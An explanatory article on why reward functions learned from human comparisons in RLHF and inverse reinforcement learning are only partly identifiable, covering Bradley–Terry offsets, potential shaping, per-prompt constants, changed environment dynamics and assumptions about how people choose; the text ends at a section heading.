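# Non-identifiable reward functions in preference learning, and whether model capacity can resolve the ambiguity

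## How is a reward function learned from comparisons, and what would it mean to identify it?

Preference learning trains an AI system from people's choices between pairs of things the system has done. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot, or reads two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. From many such choices, a learning algorithm infers a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step of behaviour or to each answer, with higher numbers meaning better. The system then learns to behave in ways that score highly. This form of the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as now one part of post-training, a larger stage of language-model development that also includes imitating example answers and training on tasks whose results a program can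 check.

Comparisons are useful because people can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough hand-written version tends to produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what the person who wrote it wanted.

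A drawback of learning from comparisons is that rewards must be inferred from choices, and more than one reward function can explain the same choices. Some of the differences between these functions don't matter in practice, but others could change what the trained system does.

### Reward, return and policy

Lambert introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. At each step, the thermostat reads the temperature (the state) and switches the heater on or off (the action). The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. In general, it assigns a probability to every action in every state, but for the thermostat it might be "on below 70, otherwise off".

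Suppose the room starts at 65° and the heater warms it to 67°, then 69°, then 70°. Each step earns the reward for the temperature it reaches, so the three rewards are 0, 1 and 1. The return is the sum of these rewards after discounting, which multiplies each reward after the first by one more factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1, than the reward before it. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.71. If the heater had stayed off and the room had cooled, the return would have been 0.

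Those three steps are a fragment. A trajectory is a whole run of states and actions from a starting state, and in the mathematical treatment by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, it never ends. For a fragment of n steps they define the return as

G = Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to n − 1,

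where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t and R is the reward function. Reinforcement learning is the search, largely by trial and error, for a policy whose expected return is as high as possible.

The setup for language models is usually much simpler. The state is a prompt x and the action is an entire response y. The response does not determine the next prompt, so each episode ends after one action and the return is the reward r(x, y), with no discounting. The policy is the language model, which gives each possible response a probability.

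A comparison consists of one prompt x and two responses, y and y′. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a real example from the PRISM dataset. A person asked whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The person preferred the longer answer, perhaps because it was more up to date, but it was also more cautious and more polite. The label records only which answer won, not which of these differences mattered.

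### From demonstrations to comparisons

Attempts to infer a reward function from human behaviour predate RLHF. Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations of an expert's behaviour to find the reward function the expert is maximising. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) proposed three algorithms for this task and described an ambiguity they called degeneracy, the existence of a large set of reward functions under which the observed policy is optimal. The set includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, since all policies do equally well under it.

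Their remedy was a heuristic that picks a reward function separating the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. This produces an answer, but the data don't show that it is the expert's reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace the underlying point, that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, to a 1998 paper by Russell.

Demonstrations also require someone who can give them, and few people can show a robot with many joints and a very non-human body how to move. Christiano and colleagues instead asked raters to compare two clips, each one to two seconds long. Raters could prefer one, call them equally good, or say that they could not compare them. Christiano and colleagues fitted a neural network's rewards to these choices while training a policy on the network's current estimates, and they showed raters clips of the policy's latest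 behaviour. With the game's or simulator's own reward hidden from the learner, between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated-robot tasks they tried. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no obvious reward formula, with about an hour of feedback.

AI laboratories took the procedure over to language models from 2019 on, for summaries, then for following instructions, and then for ChatGPT.

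### The Bradley–Terry model

Getting from choices to numbers requires an assumption about how the numbers give rise to the choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It long predates machine learning: Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, credit Zermelo with introducing it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry with formalising it in 1952. It says that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

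P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give one half, and a large gap gives near certainty. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea. For clips of behaviour, the formula replaces each score with the sum of the rewards over the clip (Christiano and colleagues did not discount the rewards).

If y has score 2 and y′ has score 1, the gap is 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.731, the model predicts that people will choose y roughly 73 times in 100.

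Fitting a reward function means looking for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Write y_w for the response that won a comparison and y_l for the one that lost. The usual objective is the average log-likelihood, and with its sign flipped it becomes a loss to minimise:

loss = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), summed over the n recorded comparisons.

If the person chose y, the example pair adds −log 0.731, or about 0.313, to the loss (using natural logarithms). If the person chose y′, it adds −log 0.269, or about 1.313. With a reward function that gave both responses the same score, the pair would add about 0.693 either way.

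With a single recorded choice this loss has no minimum, because widening the gap in favour of the winner always lowers it further. More generally, Fang and colleagues note that the estimated score of an item that wins all its comparisons goes to infinity. When many people see the same pair and disagree, the average loss does have a minimum. If 73.1 per cent of them choose y, the loss is about 0.693 at a gap of 0, 0.582 at a gap of 1 and 0.665 at a gap of 2, with the minimum at 1. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, disagreement therefore shows how much better y is, while a unanimous choice would show only that y is better.

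The reward function itself is usually a neural network, the reward model. A common recipe takes a pretrained language model, removes the final layer that predicts words, and puts in its place a part that outputs one number. In the simplest case, which Liu and colleagues work through, the score is a weighted sum,

r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y),

where φ(x, y) is the list of numbers, or features, by which the language model represents the prompt and response together, and η is a list of weights to learn. The list has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in LLaMA 7B. If φ stays fixed, fitting η is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

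The fitted reward model then replaces the human judges. The language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The algorithm maximises the expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from the original language model, because a model that drifts far can produce responses that score well only because of the reward model's errors.

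### What identification would require

Suppose that unlimited numbers of people have compared every pair of responses to every prompt, so that we know every preference probability exactly. The reward function is identifiable if only one function predicts all these probabilities, and non-identifiable if two or more do. Identifiability therefore depends on the kind of data and the assumed link between rewards and choices, not on sample size.

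The Bradley–Terry model does not meet this standard. If 5 is added to every score, the example pair has scores 7 and 6. The gap is still 1, so the predicted probability is still 0.731 and the loss is still 0.313. The same holds for every other pair, so no comparison could distinguish the old scores from the new ones. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the added number can even differ from prompt to prompt, since raters only compare responses to the same prompt.

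Practitioners have known this from the start and deal with it by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread, noting that the position of the rewards was "underdetermined". Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero, because they were combining several reward models and the median score means little if each model has its own zero point. Both conventions select one function from a set that fit the data equally well, without adding any information about what people want.

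A shift of 5 is harmless because every response keeps its rank and every policy's expected score rises by exactly 5, so the best policy stays the same. Skalse and colleagues propose a general test, in which ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the reward functions compatible with the data lead to the same result. For example, someone who only wants the best policy for one environment can use any reward function that has the same best policies as the true one.

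To "identify the reward" can mean recovering the function itself, which comparisons never allow, or recovering only what the intended use depends on. Whether the second is possible depends on which changes to the reward function, besides adding a constant, would leave the comparison data unchanged. Such changes are called invariances, and adding a constant is the simplest.

### Three problems that share a name

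Discussions of ambiguous rewards often conflate three situations that have different causes and remedies. The shift by 5 is a case of non-identifiability in the strict sense. The original and shifted rewards fit the comparisons equally well, so another million comparisons would not help. A different kind of data might. Eisenstein and colleagues observe that reward models trained on ratings of single responses, such as whether a text is toxic, have a fixed zero point.

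Suppose that every training pair resembles the one about the South African president, where the winning answer is both more accurate and longer. A reward function that scores accuracy fits these choices. So does one that scores length, and it will fit just as well on further pairs from the same source. The two disagree only when a short correct answer is compared with a long wrong one. A person could easily judge such a pair, but the training set contains none. The reward is therefore underspecified, meaning that the training set used does not determine it, and reward models that predict the choices equally well disagree on new inputs.

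The term "underspecification" comes from work on machine learning in general. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply it to any training procedure that can return many predictors with equally strong results on held-out data from the training domain. They found that such predictors can behave very differently once deployed, even when their training differed only in the random seed. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same pattern in reward models. In principle, collecting more comparisons of the right kind would fix the problem.

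Limited capacity is a separate problem. The reward functions that an architecture can represent form its model class. Capacity means how broad that class is and how fine the distinctions are that the model's features can draw. Parameter count is the usual proxy, though a crude one. If the features φ encode an answer's length but nothing about its accuracy, no choice of weights η can reward accuracy. Suppose people prefer a short correct answer to a long wrong one in some comparisons, and a long correct answer to a short wrong one in others. The model cannot fit both kinds of comparison, even with ten thousand examples of the first. The data are enough to establish that people prefer accuracy, but the model cannot represent that preference. It needs better features, which a larger network may well provide.

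The symptoms also differ. A model that lacks capacity fits its training comparisons worse than a richer model could. A reward can be non-identifiable or underspecified even when the fit is excellent, so these problems are hard to notice.

A small reward model trained on a modest dataset may have all of these problems at once, which makes it easy to blame the wrong one. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) inferred reward functions from the outputs of language models of several sizes and took weak results among the smaller ones as a sign of "persistent non-identifiability at lower capacities". This is surprising under the strict definition, because two reward functions that predict the same choices will still do so if the network is larger. Small models might do worse for some other reason, or the paper might be using the term more loosely. The claim needs testing, starting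 with an exact account of what unlimited comparisons leave undetermined.

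## Which reward functions stay indistinguishable with unlimited comparisons?

Skalse and colleagues treat each kind of data as a function f of the reward. If R is a person's true reward function, f(R) is everything that unlimited data of that kind would reveal about R. For demonstrations, f(R) is the person's policy. For noisy comparisons, it is the choice probabilities for every pair of trajectories. A learning algorithm has only f(R) to work from, so at best it can return some reward function R′ with f(R′) = f(R). No amount of this data can distinguish between reward functions that have the same value of f.

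In the same notation, let g be the function that turns a reward function into what someone wants from it, such as the best policy for a particular environment. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose exactly when any two reward functions R and R′ with f(R′) = f(R) also have g(R′) = g(R).

If the data show only which of two trajectories is better, with no errors, doubling every reward leaves the data unchanged. It also leaves the best policy unchanged, so someone who only wants a thermostat to behave well can ignore the difference. But the size of the reward matters when deciding whether an extra hour of comfort is worth the price of the electricity, because doubling the reward for comfort can change the answer.

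If two reward functions produce the same data, anything computed from that data will also be the same for both, so no later calculation can tell them apart. This lets Skalse and colleagues rank data sources by the reward functions they distinguish. One source is strictly more informative than another if it distinguishes every pair that the other does, plus some others. Some sources can't be ranked against each other because each distinguishes pairs that the other doesn't, so combining them can help.

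### Potential shaping

The most important of the changes that can escape detection is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, which must be zero for states where the run is over. The new reward function is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Each step gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves.

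Suppose a robot moves from a start state to a middle state and then to an end state, with a discount factor of 0.5. The first step earns 1 and the second earns 6, so the return is 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4. Giving the middle state a potential of 4 and the other two a potential of 0 raises the first reward by 0.5 × 4 = 2, to 3, and lowers the second by 4, to 2. The return is still 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, because the second step's loss of 4 is discounted to 2, which cancels the first step's gain.

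Suppose the robot can also go straight from start to end for a reward of 5. This step skips the middle state, so its reward is 5 under both reward functions. The direct route earns one point more than the other route under both functions, so a person comparing the two routes would make the same choices under either.

The same cancellation happens at every intermediate state of a longer run. Only the two ends are left over, so for a fragment of n steps

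G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

In an infinite trajectory, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero, so the return falls by Φ(s₀). If every starting state has the same potential k, every trajectory's return falls by k, whatever the potentials of the other states, and the differences between returns stay the same.

So the rewards for individual steps can differ greatly even though the returns agree. With a potential of 12 at the middle state, the robot's first step is worth 7 and its second is worth −6, which appears to punish reaching the end. This reward function is as good as the original for choosing a route, but someone who reads it step by step could easily misjudge what the person wanted.

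### What each kind of comparison leaves open

Skalse and colleagues work out which reward functions remain indistinguishable under several kinds of data. They assume that noisy choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule applied to returns, with a known noise level. In the table, an impossible transition is one that the environment never produces, and an unreachable transition is one that does not occur in any run from a starting state.

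| Data, in unlimited amounts | Changes to the reward function that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Any change to impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; any change to unreachable transitions |
| The exact return of every whole trajectory | Shaping with zero potential at all starting states; any change to unreachable transitions |
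| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Multiplication by a positive number; any change to impossible transitions; in some environments, much more |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least shaping with equal potential at all starting states, multiplication by a positive number, and any change to unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless preferences between gambles over whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; multiplication by a positive number; any change to unreachable transitions |

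The result for noisy comparisons of fragments looks almost too good, since it fixes the reward of every step that can happen. The proof relies on very short fragments. Compare a single step with an empty fragment, which has no steps and a return of 0. The chance P of choosing the step is then σ(βR), where β is a number that sets how consistent the choices are, and solving for the reward gives

R = (1/β) · log(P / (1 − P)).

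If β is 1 and people choose a step over nothing 88 per cent of the time, the step's reward is about 2. Repeating this for every possible step recovers the whole reward function.

In practice, nobody shows raters an empty clip. Skalse and colleagues note that the result depends on such flexible comparisons, and they leave the effect of minimum and maximum clip lengths to future work. For example, if both clips in every pair have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every step's reward changes both returns by the same amount, so no comparison can detect it.

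This constant can be harmful when runs vary in length. A robot that earns −1 for each step until it reaches its goal does best by hurrying. If 2 is added to the reward for every step, the robot earns 1 for each step before the goal and does best by never arriving. Normalizing the rewards to an average of zero does not help, because it sets the constant only by convention.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the researchers added 50 pairs of clips with synthetic labels to each preference dataset to compensate for the missing information about the constant. The reward functions they then learned led to near-optimal behaviour more often on every dataset. The theorem about fragments is therefore better read as an upper limit on what comparisons can reveal than as a description of ordinary preference data.

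When the comparisons are between whole trajectories, there is no empty trajectory to compare against. An algorithm can learn how much better or worse each trajectory is than a chosen reference, but not the return of the reference itself. It therefore recovers every return up to one shared constant, which leaves exactly the freedom given in the table. Knowing the exact return of every trajectory would remove only that constant, so noisy choices reveal nearly as much as exact returns.

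The ambiguity that remains with unlimited comparisons does not harm a policy trained in the same environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by some combination of shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and what they call S′-redistribution, which keeps the expected reward of every action the same. The only changes that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories cannot detect are of these kinds or affect transitions that never occur.

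### Why noisy choices reveal more than perfect ones

When comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, a judge who sometimes makes mistakes is more informative than one who never does.

Suppose one reward function gives the worst, middle and best of three outcomes rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and another gives them 0, 2 and 3. A perfect judge always picks best over middle and middle over worst under either function, so repeating these comparisons, even a million times, would not show which function is the true one.

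The difference matters when an action has an uncertain result. Suppose one action leads to the worst or the best outcome with equal chance, and another leads to the middle outcome for certain. The gamble has an expected reward of 1.5 under both functions, so it is the better action if the middle outcome is worth 1 and the worse action if it is worth 2. A system that learned the wrong function would choose wrongly in this case, even though it agreed with every choice the judge had made.

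A noisy judge's choice frequencies would reveal how far apart the rewards are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the middle option over the worst about 73 per cent of the time if the rewards for worst, middle and best are 0, 1 and 3, and about 88 per cent of the time if they are 0, 2 and 3. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) treats a known choice frequency as an equation constraining the returns, and a hard preference as only an inequality.

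Noise helps only because the error rate depends on the size of the difference in reward. If people picked the worse item 10 per cent of the time regardless of that difference, every pair would split 90 to 10 and the frequencies would reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues also caution that many other kinds of noise do not carry this information, so the result depends on the assumption about how people choose.

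Perfect comparisons of fragments can sometimes reveal the relative sizes of rewards through ties. Skalse and colleagues construct an environment with one state and two actions, where the first action earns 1 and the second earns 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice also returns 1 + γ, so a perfect judge would rate it equal to taking the second action once. If γ = 0.5, the tie implies that the second action is worth 1.5 times the first. The comparisons therefore determine both rewards up to multiplication by the same positive number.

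They also construct an environment at the other extreme, where one step has a positive reward and every later step has zero reward. The judge can only report that a fragment with the rewarded step beats one without it, so any positive value for that reward fits the comparisons. In general, noiseless comparisons of fragments rule out all changes to the reward function except, at most, those that keep the order of the step rewards and keep zeros at zero. How many of these changes remain possible depends on the environment, and in some environments too many remain to find the best policy.

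Asking the judge about gambles also reveals the relative sizes of the differences in reward. The judge chooses between getting the middle of three outcomes for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The judge is indifferent at p = 1/3 if the rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and at p = 2/3 if they are 0, 2 and 3. This is the method behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility, and it leaves only the unit and the zero point of the returns free. For a reward function over steps, a free zero point amounts to freedom to apply shaping and to assign any values to unreachable transitions.

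### One free constant for every prompt

In the usual setup for language models, a run is one response to one prompt. The response leads to an end state with a potential of zero, so shaping subtracts Φ(x) from the score of every response to the prompt x. This is equivalent to adding the constant that Eisenstein and colleagues described, here called C(x).

Adding a constant to the reward leaves preferences unchanged, and that constant can differ from prompt to prompt only because raters compare responses to the same prompt. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) gives the more general condition that shaping is guaranteed to preserve preferences between two distributions over trajectories only if both have the same distribution of starting states. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory also allows comparisons between responses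 to different prompts, so the restriction comes from how people collect the data.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, C(x) is the only part of the reward function that unlimited comparisons leave undetermined. Each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in score, so the probabilities determine the difference between every two responses to a prompt. With a million prompts, a million constants remain undetermined, one for each prompt.

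None of these constants affects the policy that training aims for, even with the penalty for drifting from the original model π₀. The best policy for each prompt gives a response a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Adding C(x) multiplies this expression by exp(C(x) / λ) for every response. Since the probabilities must sum to one, the shared factor drops out.

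The same cancellation occurs in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that adding a constant to all of the model's internal scores for one prompt does not change its policy.

In practice, the constant can still affect the path that training takes. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that DPO makes identical updates with and without the added constant, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this purpose, does not. PPO compares each response's score with a second network's estimate of the expected score. If all the scores for a prompt rise by 5, every response looks better relative to that estimate until the estimate rises too. The same policy still maximises the objective, but a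 training run of limited length might produce a different one.

#### Comparing scores across prompts

The constant does matter when someone compares scores for different prompts. Suppose the responses to one prompt score 2 and 1, the responses to another score 1.5 and 0, and a developer keeps the two highest-scoring responses of the four for further training. Those are the top response to each prompt. Adding 5 to the scores for the second prompt doesn't change any prediction about human choices, but the developer would now keep both of its responses and none from the first prompt.

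Developers do use reward models to filter training data in this way. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much the offsets matter, using 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset with four responses each, all rated by people for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They used each of six reward models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to select the top 30 per cent of the pool. The selected responses averaged 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection.

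Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then changed only the offsets, by subtracting the reward model's average score on a separate set of responses to each prompt. This kept every ranking within a prompt but replaced 23 to 50 per cent of the selected responses and lowered the average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

So the original offsets carried useful information about quality, even in the three models trained on pairwise preferences, whose training objective does not constrain the offsets. One likely reason is that a single network scores all the prompts. If it learns to score accurate answers higher within each prompt, it will tend to score an accurate answer to one question above an inaccurate answer to another. In that case the information comes from the network's structure rather than the comparisons, and is not guaranteed to be right.

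Another of their measurements gives a reason not to rely on it. The estimated share of variation that lies between prompts is about zero for the human ratings in HelpSteer2, a later dataset, but was between 34 and 64 per cent for the six reward models' scores. Much of the difference in the models' scores between prompts therefore did not correspond to any difference in the ratings.

Training on comparisons alone also doesn't penalise wrong offsets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise matched models of 1.7 billion parameters with and without a term that pulls each prompt's average score towards its average human rating. The models without the term ranked responses within a prompt slightly more accurately (76.1 against 75.3 per cent), but the responses they selected across prompts had ratings 0.12 points lower. A benchmark that tests only rankings within prompts would therefore give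 higher scores to the models that are worse at selecting responses across prompts.

#### Combining several reward models

The constants also cause trouble when developers combine reward models to get a more reliable score. Suppose three models score two responses to the same prompt. The first gives them 3 and 0, the second 2 and 1, and the third 0 and 1. Two of the three models score the first response higher, and its median score is also higher, at 2 versus 1.

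Adding 10 to both of the first model's scores and subtracting 10 from both of the second model's doesn't change the human choices that any of the three models predicts. But the median is now always the third model's score, 0 for the first response and 1 for the second, even though the third model is the one that ranked the responses differently from the other two. Taking the minimum fails in a similar way, because the minimum is always the score from the model with the lowest offset. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore imposed a shared zero point on their models.

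A plain average is safer because each model's offset shifts both responses' averages equally. In this example, the first response's average score is one point above the second's both before and after the shifts. The average still has an arbitrary offset for each prompt, so it is no better than a single model's score for comparing responses across prompts. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models makes comparisons depend on the offsets again, even within a prompt, because the offsets change how far apart the models' scores are.

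A more elaborate reward model can have more quantities to identify. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers models that output an average and a spread for each response, and shows that multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same positive number also leaves the comparison probabilities unchanged.

### When the environment changes

The guarantees about policies assume that the environment's dynamics, meaning the probabilities of where each action leads, stay fixed. But developers often want to learn a reward in one environment and use it in another, such as when they train a robot in a simulator before deploying it in the real world.

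The main obstacle is S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. For example, a robot that steps onto ice might be equally likely to slide left or right. The true reward function gives 1 in either case, while another gives 11 for sliding left and −9 for sliding right. The expected reward is 1 under both, so the two functions have the same best policies and cannot be distinguished using demonstrations.

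On a different patch of ice, the robot slides left 60 per cent of the time. The true expected reward is still 1, but under the other function it is 0.6 × 11 − 0.4 × 9 = 3. More generally, if the rewards are 1 + k for left and 1 − k for right, the expected reward on the new ice is 1 + 0.2k, which can be any number, depending on k. For example, it is −100 when k is −505.

Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this example. For any choice of expected rewards for the actions whose results have different probabilities in the new environment, there is a reward function that has exactly those expected rewards there and differs from the true one only by S′-redistribution in the old environment. If the dynamics differ in enough places, data that are unaffected by S′-redistribution leave the reward in the new environment essentially unconstrained. The difference in dynamics can be small.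 If the robot slid left 50.1 per cent of the time, the expected reward would be 1 + 0.002k, and a larger k would have the same effect.

Skalse and Abate give an example in which the learned reward reverses the behaviour. A robot moves on a grid with a slippery floor, so trying to go right moves it right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal chance. The other directions work the same way. On this floor, two different reward functions both give an expected reward of 1 for trying to go right and −1 for trying to go left. On a floor that isn't slippery, one rewards going right and the other rewards going left.

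This is possible because the rewards for diagonal moves can offset a difference in the rewards for straight moves. One function might give 1 for any move that goes right, whether straight or diagonally. The other might give −1 for a move straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, which also averages to 1. If both functions flip these signs for leftward moves, they agree about every action on the slippery floor.

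#### How far this applies to comparisons

The theorem applies to data that S′-redistribution leaves unchanged, which includes demonstrations and anything else that depends only on the expected rewards of actions. S′-redistribution can change comparisons of actual trajectories. A rater who sees one clip of the robot sliding left and another of it sliding right will be indifferent if both slides have a reward of 1, but will nearly always pick left if the left slide has a reward of 11 and the right slide −9. Comparisons therefore avoid this problem for results that can happen in the training environment. They don't constrain the rewards of results that cannot happen there, some of which may become possible in a new environment.

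A change in the discount can also make two reward functions disagree about the best behaviour when comparisons of whole trajectories could not distinguish them, because the terms added by potential shaping cancel at only one discount. In the earlier example of the robot with a middle state, the original rewards on the longer route were 1 and 6, the shaped rewards were 3 and 2, and the direct route earned 5. At a discount of 0.5, the direct route was best under both functions. At a discount of 0.9, the original rewards give the longer route a return of 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so it is now best. The shaped rewards give it 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8, so the direct route is still best. Unlimited comparisons of whole trajectories at a discount of 0.5 could not have shown which function was right.

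A language model that answers one prompt at a time has no later steps, so neither the dynamics nor the discount can change in this way. The results are more relevant to robots and other systems that act over many steps.

Theorem 4.2 also relies on rewards that can depend on the successor state, the state an action leads to. If the reward can depend only on the current state and the action, it cannot differ between sliding left and sliding right, so S′-redistribution is no longer possible. But the restriction helps only if the true reward fits it. The thermostat's reward depended on the resulting temperature, and people often care about results in the same way.

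Restricting the reward to states and actions does not remove all the difficulty. Shaping can still add the expected potential of the next state, which depends on the dynamics, so a change that preserves the ranking of policies in one environment can alter it in another.

These are worst-case results, and how worrying they are depends on which of the compatible reward functions an algorithm is likely to return. A function that gives −504 for sliding left and 506 for sliding right fits demonstrations on the original ice just as well as one that gives 1 for both, but an algorithm biased toward simple reward functions would be unlikely to return it. Skalse and Abate discuss the possibility that, if the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm has this bias, it may be enough for the guarantees to hold among simple reward functions. Both functions would still fit the data equally well,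 so the case for the simpler one would rest on an assumption about what people want.

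## What further ambiguity comes from how people choose?

The Bradley–Terry model turns choices into scores only by assuming how people choose. With a noise parameter β in the formula, the chance of picking y over y′ is σ(β(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))). A person picks y about 73 per cent of the time if β is 1 and the scores for y and y′ are 2 and 1, and also if β is −1 and the scores are −2 and −1. The first person likes y better and usually picks the answer they like better, while the second likes y less and usually picks the answer they like less. No comparison can distinguish between these two people. The usual assumption that β is positive is sensible, but it comes from general knowledge about people, not from the comparisons.

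### Separating what people want from how they choose

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalize this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's skills and biases. They assume that an observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R) but knows it perfectly, and they ask which pairs of planner and reward function could have produced it.

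Any reward function could be part of such a pair, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward. Watching the person in more environments can remove much of the ambiguity if they always act optimally, but it may not help if they don't. An AI system designed to help this person also has no safe policy. Using a result of Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann note that for every policy, some compatible reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

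The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Take a person who wants to save money but often overspends. These are some of the explanations that fit their behaviour exactly:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| To save money | Plans sensibly but often gives in to impulse |
| To do, at each moment, exactly what they in fact do | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
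| To avoid, at each moment, exactly what they in fact do | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Nothing, since every reward is zero | Follows one fixed policy whatever the rewards |
| Not to save money | Treats any reward function as the impulsive planner would treat its negative |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to compute π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. The three explanations in the middle of the table consist of π plus a few lines of code, so they are close to this minimum. The last explanation differs from the sensible one only by two minus signs, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

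These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The argument also needs the sensible explanation to be more complex than the empty ones, which is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to how much detail a full account of human bias would need. For example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, can shift what people will pay for something, and the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person may change their mind. An explanation that settles these questions has to contain information that the policy does not.

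So behaviour plus a general preference for simplicity is not enough. This does not show how much more is needed, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that "minimal assumptions about planner and reward" will be enough, with the rest inferred from data. People often agree about what others want and where those others go wrong, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work from 2015 that infers preferences together with particular biases, such as placing too much weight on the near future. They also cite a first attempt from 2019 to learn the planner itself, which starts with a roughly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent.

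Ranking answers doesn't require the logistic formula. It is enough to assume that people pick the better of two answers more than half the time, by an unknown margin that may vary from pair to pair. Unlimited comparisons then determine the order of all the answers to a prompt, and therefore the best one, but not how much better one answer is than another.

### Judging decisions instead of adding up rewards

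For clips of behaviour, the usual formula assumes that people compare the total rewards in the two clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret, the amount by which the actions in a clip reduce the best return that was still achievable. If actions have predictable results and there is no discounting,

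regret = V\*(s₀) − (total reward in the clip + V\*(sₙ)),

where V\*(s) is the best achievable return from state s, and s₀ and sₙ are the clip's first and last states. A clip in which every action is optimal has zero regret, and any other clip has positive regret. The chance of preferring one clip is the logistic function of the other clip's regret minus its own.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. In a simple version, the goal is a door at one end of a long corridor. One clip shows the robot taking two steps towards the door, and another shows two steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so someone who added up the rewards would have no preference. The steps towards the door have no regret. Each step away has a regret of 2, one point for the step itself and one for the step needed to undo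 it, so that clip has a regret of 4. Someone who judges by regret picks the clip that approaches the door about 98 per cent of the time.

A learner that models regret can explain these choices with the true reward of −1 per step. A learner that assumes people add up rewards has to give one clip four points more than the other, for example by giving 1 for each step towards the door and −1 for each step away. With these rewards, a robot that wanders back and forth before reaching the door earns as much as one that goes straight there. Adding an undetectable constant to every step could again make never arriving the best option.

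A learner can also make the opposite mistake, assuming that someone chooses by regret when they actually add up rewards. That person has no preference between the two clips, so the learner would conclude that walking away from the door is as good as approaching it.

#### What the identifiability theorem establishes

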